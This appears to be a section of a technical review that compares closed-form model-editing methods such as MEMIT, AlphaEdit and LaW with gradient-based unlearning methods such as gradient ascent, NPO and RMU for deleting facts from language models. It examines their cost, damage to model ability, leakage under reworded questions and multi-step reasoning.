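To roughly quantify the comparison, let a and b be the probabilities that the model recalls the first and second fact, and c the probability that it combines them correctly. If these are independent, accuracy is abc on the question alone and bc when the prompt supplies the first fact. Perfectly deleting the first fact sets a to zero and leaves bc unchanged, so any fall in bc is damage to the model's recall of the second fact or its ability to combine the two.

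The TriviaQA results of Merullo and colleagues illustrate this for questions that need one fact. Accuracy fell to 83% of its original value when the model answered from memory, and to 95% when it was given the article. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 88%, so the model lost about 12% of its recall, in addition to a 5% loss in its ability to use a text. The split is approximate, because the unedited model did slightly worse with the article than without it, which suggests that the two tests differed in other ways.

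Wang and colleagues didn't test washed models in this way, but edits often fail to carry over to questions that build on them. Ren and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions that depended on the edit, such as those that used another name, reversed the relation or needed a further step.

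*STEAM* (2025) suggests why a model may fail to use an edited fact in multi-step reasoning. The probability of the answer builds up gradually from layer to layer for an ordinary fact, but jumps in the middle layers for an edited one. The edit seems to work as a shortcut to a particular output, which wouldn't help when the fact is only an intermediate step. After a deletion, the same weakness could leave the old fact available for multi-step questions even though the model no longer states it when asked directly.

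Edits can also damage reasoning. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studied this in models trained on synthetic facts, where the right answer to every inference is known. ROME edits that contradicted the training data lowered accuracy on questions combining several facts by 1.4 points when the new answer was close to the true one and by 78 points when it was furthest away. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by 22 points. It is still unclear whether an end-of-text token counts as a distant answer, which matters when choosing a replacement target.

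Erasure is harder to test in models that reason at length. Ren and colleagues describe cases in which the edited reasoning model began with the new answer, then returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned, or invented an explanation to reconcile the two. A washed reasoning model might likewise fail to complete "James Gobbo resides in" but mention Toorak several hundred words later. The ten-token test would count that fact as erased, so a tester has to let the model finish and search both its reasoning and its answer.

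## Comparison with gradient-based unlearning on cost, utility and leakage

Most unlearning research trains the model further with a loss that rewards forgetting, rather than solving an equation for the new weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* attributes the popularity of these gradient-based methods to how easily they fit into existing training pipelines. In published comparisons they often destroy the model, but those results are partly due to how the researchers ran the methods.

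### How the training losses work

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the loss that ordinary training lowers. This loss is −log p, where p is, for example, the probability that the model gives "Toorak" after "James Gobbo resides in". The slope of log p with respect to the answer's logit is 1 − p, so it is small while p is near 1 and largest when p is near 0, after the model has already lost the fact. Because the loss has no upper limit, someone has to decide when to stop.

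Other methods add something to hold the model in place:

- Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on a retain set, a sample of questions the model should still answer.
- KL minimisation penalises the model for predicting differently from the original model on the retain set.
- Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to the listed questions, usually with a retain set as well.
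- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the unlimited loss with one that levels off.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the hidden states instead of the answers.

NPO is derived from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, measured against the original model. NPO keeps only the part about the rejected answer and minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

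where p₀ is the answer's original probability and β a constant. With β = 1, the push on log p has dropped to about 2% of its starting strength by the time the answer has lost 99% of its probability.

RMU picks a random direction u and minimises

‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₀ its original value, x_f a text to forget, x_r a text to retain, and c and α are constants. Like editing, RMU gives the hidden state a target vector, but the vector is arbitrary and the weights change step by step.

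### The training methods on Wiki-Latest

Wang and colleagues compared MEMIT and LaW with five training methods. FT fine-tunes the model to produce the end-of-text token after each prompt. ME-FT does the same but computes the loss only on that token and mixes in unrelated sentences. FT-UL raises the loss on whole factual sentences, and SeUL raises it only on the words of the answer. WOH, which other researchers devised to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from a model, first trains a copy of the model further on the facts, then trains the original model away from the outputs that the copy makes more likely.

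The table shows the share of known Wiki-Latest facts left and the average accuracy on the three reasoning benchmarks, both in per cent.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, facts left | GPT-2 XL, accuracy | GPT-J, facts left | GPT-J, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 65.6 |
| FT | 4.5 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 48.7 |
| ME-FT | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| FT-UL | 0.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| SeUL | 0.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
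| WOH | 46.7 | 29.1 | 0.1 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT | 29.7 | 50.3 | 25.4 | 64.4 |
| LaW | 19.3 | 48.3 | 13.9 | 63.2 |

Four of the five training methods reduced GPT-J to guessing, which averages about 17%. Their near-perfect forgetting scores don't show that they erased the targeted facts, because a model that can't write would fail to name Toorak even if it still stored that fact.

SeUL raised log perplexity on ordinary web text from 2.66 to 96.95 in GPT-2 XL and from 2.31 to 121.94 in GPT-J. If these are natural logarithms, a model that gave each of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would score about 10.8. SeUL therefore left both models much worse than uniform guessing because they gave high probability to the wrong tokens, as expected when training raises a loss without limit.

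Most methods did less harm on the shorter lists, but FT-UL still ruined both models. SeUL removed 90% of the known zsRE facts from GPT-2 XL and lowered its average accuracy by only 2 points. On CounterFact it erased all the known facts but lowered accuracy by 15 points. It did no noticeable harm to GPT-J on either short list, but left 74% of the zsRE facts and 54% of the CounterFact facts in place.

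Plain fine-tuning towards the end-of-text token matched MEMIT in one test, on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL. It left 17.8% of the facts in the model, and average accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 19.3% and 49.8% for MEMIT. It did much worse on the other short-list tests, leaving 40% to 62% of the facts.

### Was it a fair contest?

Wang and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the list for each training method and model, though for SeUL the paper gives one pass in the main text and three in the appendix. The Wiki-Latest list for GPT-2 XL is 22 times as long as the zsRE list, so at the same batch size SeUL made 22 times as many updates. The collapse may therefore come from overtraining as much as from the number of facts. They also chose a λ for MEMIT on each list but used the same learning rate for SeUL throughout.

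A fairer test would stop each training run once the model retained as many of the listed facts as it does after LaW, then compare the models' remaining abilities. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. With more training, FT easily reached zero accuracy on the listed facts, but perplexity became enormous.

The methods also used different data. FT-UL, SeUL and WOH had no retain set, so their training included no examples of what the model should keep. MEMIT and LaW used the key covariance, which summarises 100,000 samples of ordinary text and serves the same purpose as a retain set. A retain set alone might not have been enough, however, because ME-FT trained on unrelated sentences and still collapsed on Wiki-Latest.

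Lin and colleagues repeat the imbalance in their 2026 experiments. They write that they chose gradient ascent as a baseline because it uses only the forget set, as editing methods do. But their own method draws on 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

### Forty facts in a chat model

Li and colleagues gave a retain set to all four of their training methods except gradient ascent. They deleted 40 pretrained facts from Llama 2 7B, with generic refusals as the editing targets, and measured the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-1). The unedited model scored 0.82.

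| Method | Deleted facts (lower is better) | Facts to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Refusal training | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

(Li and colleagues call refusal training "DPO", but the loss they print is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and retained answers, without any comparison between answers.)

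Some methods in both families wrecked the model. AlphaEdit and WISE held up best, and Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong baseline, especially for pretrained knowledge. The choice of 40 facts makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. The next table gives both scores for other list lengths, with the score on deleted facts first.

| Facts deleted | Gradient difference | AlphaEdit |
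|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 / 0.60 | 0.19 / 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.08 / 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.07 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.17 / 0.76 | 0.11 / 0.75 |

Gradient difference did worst at the length used in the main comparison. It was slightly ahead of AlphaEdit at 60 facts, and at 100 facts it scored 0.00 on the deleted facts and 0.78 on the others, which is close to perfect.

Some of that success may come from how retention was tested. The dataset has only 217 questions, and gradient difference draws its retain set from those not on the forget list. With 100 facts deleted, 117 questions remain for both training and testing, so the model may have been tested on questions it was trained to retain.

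The ranking also changes with the model, and neither family leads reliably across the three tested. On Mistral 7B, from a starting score of 0.86, gradient difference scored 0.00 and 0.52, AlphaEdit 0.26 and 0.66, and WISE 0.05 and 0.13. Gradient difference ranks first there on Li and colleagues' combined measure. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference forgot almost nothing, and AlphaEdit came out ahead although it still scored 0.52 on the deleted facts.

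### Knowledge from fine-tuning

The training methods did better on facts the models had learned by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B the contents of invented contracts from the PISTOL benchmark, then deleted 20 of the facts. Refusal training scored 0.18 on the deleted facts and 0.86 on the rest. AlphaEdit scored 0.05 on the deleted facts but only 0.25 on the rest, so it erased most of the contracts it should have kept.

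They suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler explanation is that AlphaEdit's covariance came from general text, which contains nothing like these contracts, so it gave the neighbouring contract facts little protection. The contract questions also resemble one another closely, so an update for one would tend to affect the others. Gradient difference and refusal training, by contrast, had other contract questions in their retain sets.

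Hossain and Kagal, whose paper shares its title with Hossain's 2025 MIT thesis, also tested erasure on facts learned through fine-tuning, using TOFU's invented authors. Their results depend heavily on the standard used to judge erasure. In the table, utility combines nine scores on questions outside the forget set. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the deleted facts.

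| Method | Overlap with deleted answers | Utility | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.54 | below 0.001 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| WISE, "dummy" | 0.97 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| IKE, false answer | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

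Hossain and Kagal conclude that editing can surpass the older methods in quality of forgetting, but only ROME and IKE pass their test. ROME had broken the model, and IKE puts instructions in the prompt without changing any weights. WISE scored 0.97 because the software didn't apply its edits while the model generated text, so the score doesn't show how well the method works.

By the output standard, gradient difference did best among the methods that changed the weights. It failed the retraining standard because it forgot too much. A model that never saw the facts still has an overlap of 0.41, because it writes plausible sentences that share words with the true answers. Gradient difference also reduced overlap on the authors it should have remembered from 0.98 to 0.47, a loss that the utility score largely does not reflect.

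### A thousand facts in newer models

Lin and colleagues report the largest comparison on newer models, with 1,000 facts. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The answer columns give the average probability of the erased answers, and the "other facts" columns give accuracy on facts the model should keep, both in per cent.

| Method | CounterFact answers | Other facts | Perplexity | zsRE answers | Other facts | Perplexity |
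|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27.7 | 23.4 | 7.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 275 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 9.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.3 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 34.6 | 31.5 | 7.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.5 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 7.9 |

On CounterFact, the closed-form methods clearly outperformed fine-tuning. On zsRE, they barely erased anything, while fine-tuning towards a new output halved the answers' probability and lowered accuracy on other facts by about a third. With Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning on zsRE lowered the answers' probability from 31.4% to 24.7% and accuracy on other facts only from 29.0% to 27.0%. MEMIT lowered the answers' probability to 30.3% and AlphaEdit to 28.6%.

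One possible reason fine-tuning fails so badly on CounterFact but not on zsRE is the form of the prompts. CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences, and training a model to stop after a thousand of them may teach it to stop after any unfinished sentence. Wang and colleagues' results for FT on Wiki-Latest, which also uses unfinished sentences, look similar. GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 51% to 15% on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply a word, but only to 43% and 41% on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

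Lin and colleagues tested NPO in a smaller experiment, erasing 50 CounterFact facts from Llama 3.2 3B. The erased answers kept an average probability of 16% to 17% whether NPO trained three layers or the whole model, compared with 0.4% for ZeroUnlearn. NPO hardly changed perplexity, so training could probably have gone much further before damaging the model. On RWKU, NPO on all weights scored within a quarter of a point of ZeroUnlearn at two of the three difficulty levels. None of these experiments included RMU, so they don't show how mass-editing compares with a well-tuned version of either method.

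### Why MEMIT broke after 40 facts

MEMIT deleted 1,000 facts from Llama 3.1 8B with almost no rise in perplexity, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, 40 facts were enough to destroy Llama 2 7B. The two experiments differ in several ways.

One possible explanation for the collapse is that the facts were edited one after another. Li and colleagues blame long sequences of edits, which suggests that they worked this way instead of solving for all the facts together in a joint update. But when Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-J one fact at a time, MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits, so sequential editing alone doesn't explain a collapse at 40.

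Li and colleagues estimated the covariance from a small text sample, which may have contributed. If the sample contains little data in some direction, the estimate there can be too low, and its inverse then allows a large weight change. They also kept the editing toolkit's default λ. AlphaEdit did not break down with the same reduced sample, perhaps because its formula also penalises large weight changes and changes that disturb earlier edits.

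MEMIT's performance also depends on the model. It did worse on Llama 2 7B than on GPT-J in tests by Wang and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues.

The number of edits poorly explains the damage to retained facts. Overlap on those facts was 0.21 after 20 ordinary MEMIT edits, but 0.71 after 20 edits that each merged four questions. Something about the individual edits caused the damage, but the experiments don't isolate what.

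### Running time and memory

Solving the equation takes little of the total time in a closed-form deletion. When Lin and colleagues timed the short-list version of ZeroUnlearn on Llama 3.2 3B, the singular value decomposition took less than 0.6 seconds on average, even for 1,000 facts. The complete deletion took 0.04 hours for 10 facts and 3.35 to 3.82 hours for 1,000, or 12 to 14 seconds per fact.

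MEMIT has the same imbalance, with about seven-eighths of its time spent on the target vectors. It took 7.44 hours to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, or 2.7 seconds per fact. The difference between the two rates does not mean that MEMIT is faster, because the models, software and probably the hardware differ. LaW must take more computation than MEMIT, since it adds optimisation and testing to MEMIT's calculation.

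None of these studies reports a running time for the training methods, but one can estimate the work by counting gradient computations. MEMIT takes 25 gradient steps to find each fact's target. SeUL, according to the appendix, goes through the list of facts three times. For the 40,182 facts that GPT-J gets right, that is about 1 million gradient computations for MEMIT and 120,000 for SeUL. Each MEMIT computation takes less work because it adjusts one vector and leaves the weights alone, but it also covers several versions of the prompt. Gradient difference roughly doubles the work of gradient ascent because it trains on one retained example for every forgotten one. So one training run is probably faster than one MEMIT deletion of the same facts.

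Gradient-based unlearning loses some of that advantage when settings need tuning. The target vectors don't depend on λ, so an editor can save them and re-solve the equation for each new value. At the timings for 10,000 facts, trying five values of λ would take about 11 hours, instead of 37 if the vectors were recomputed each time. Trying a new learning rate requires repeating the training, although checkpoints saved during one run show the effect of stopping earlier.

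Editing needs less memory than full fine-tuning, which with the common Adam optimiser stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, that takes about 96 gigabytes for GPT-J and 24 for GPT-2 XL. Wang and colleagues used graphics cards with 48 gigabytes. They trained GPT-2 XL in full but used LoRA for GPT-J, which trains only small low-rank additions to the weights. ZeroUnlearn's complete procedure used 15 to 17 gigabytes, not much more than its 3-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bytes per weight. LoRA removes most of editing's memory advantage over full fine-tuning, so memory is a reason to avoid full fine-tuning but not to avoid all gradient-based unlearning.

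### The same attack on both families

Comparing leakage requires running the same attack on both families, with the same facts and model. Li and colleagues deleted the 40 facts from Llama 2 7B with methods from each family, then attacked the resulting models with questions that GPT-4 had reworded. The last column gives the share of answer tokens that ranked among the model's top 100 for the reworded questions. Lower values are better throughout the table.

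| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | Answer tokens in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Refusal training | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

AlphaEdit leaked least in the generated answers, with about a third as much overlap as gradient difference. Both training methods hid the answer tokens better than AlphaEdit did in the rankings, but the ranking measure looks unreliable. GRACE, an editing method that hardly changed the model's answers, scored only 0.07 on it, although its overlap on the reworded questions was 0.80. A model that gives the right answer should rank that answer's tokens highly, so the measure may use the wrong position in the output.

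The reworded contract questions are even less informative. After 40 deletions, WISE scored 0.81 on the original questions and 0.19 on the reworded ones, while GRACE scored 1.00 and 0.22. Rewording a question can't erase anything, so the fine-tuned model probably never learned to answer the reworded versions.

In Lin and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrasing the zsRE questions had little effect on the probability of the erased answers. For the paraphrased questions, that probability averaged 20% after fine-tuning, 34% after MEMIT and 33% after AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning thus leaked least on zsRE, but it also did the most damage to other facts.

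These are all black-box tests. The white-box evidence can't be used to rank editing against gradient-based unlearning, because the two were attacked in different ways. Patil and colleagues attacked the hidden states of models edited mainly with ROME and MEMIT, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* retrained models that had forgotten through gradient training. Boglioni and colleagues did test AlphaEdit alongside other unlearning methods on planted email addresses, but AlphaEdit targeted the right weights no better than the best of the other methods.

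*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* questions both gradient-based unlearning and localized editing. It argues that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Localized editing assumes that the knowledge can be isolated, which is only approximately true at scale. Resistance to reversal is therefore not a good reason to choose one family over the other.

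### When to use which

For removing a long list of pretrained facts in triple form, a joint closed-form update is a better starting point than gradient-based unlearning. It is the only approach shown to remove tens of thousands of facts and leave the model usable, although it fails to remove thousands of others. It also suits developers without a good retain set, because they can estimate the covariance from general text.

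Gradient-based training is the better choice when the material doesn't break down into triples, as with articles, computer code or instructions for making a weapon. RMU, for instance, needs only texts to forget and texts to keep. Training also seems better for facts added by fine-tuning, if the developer still has the rest of the fine-tuning data to use as a retain set. Gradient ascent alone is a poor choice in either case.

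For a few dozen pretrained facts, the evidence doesn't consistently favour either family of methods. Whether AlphaEdit or gradient difference performed better depended on the model and the number of facts, so a developer would do better to test both on the model in question, using held-back facts that neither method has used.
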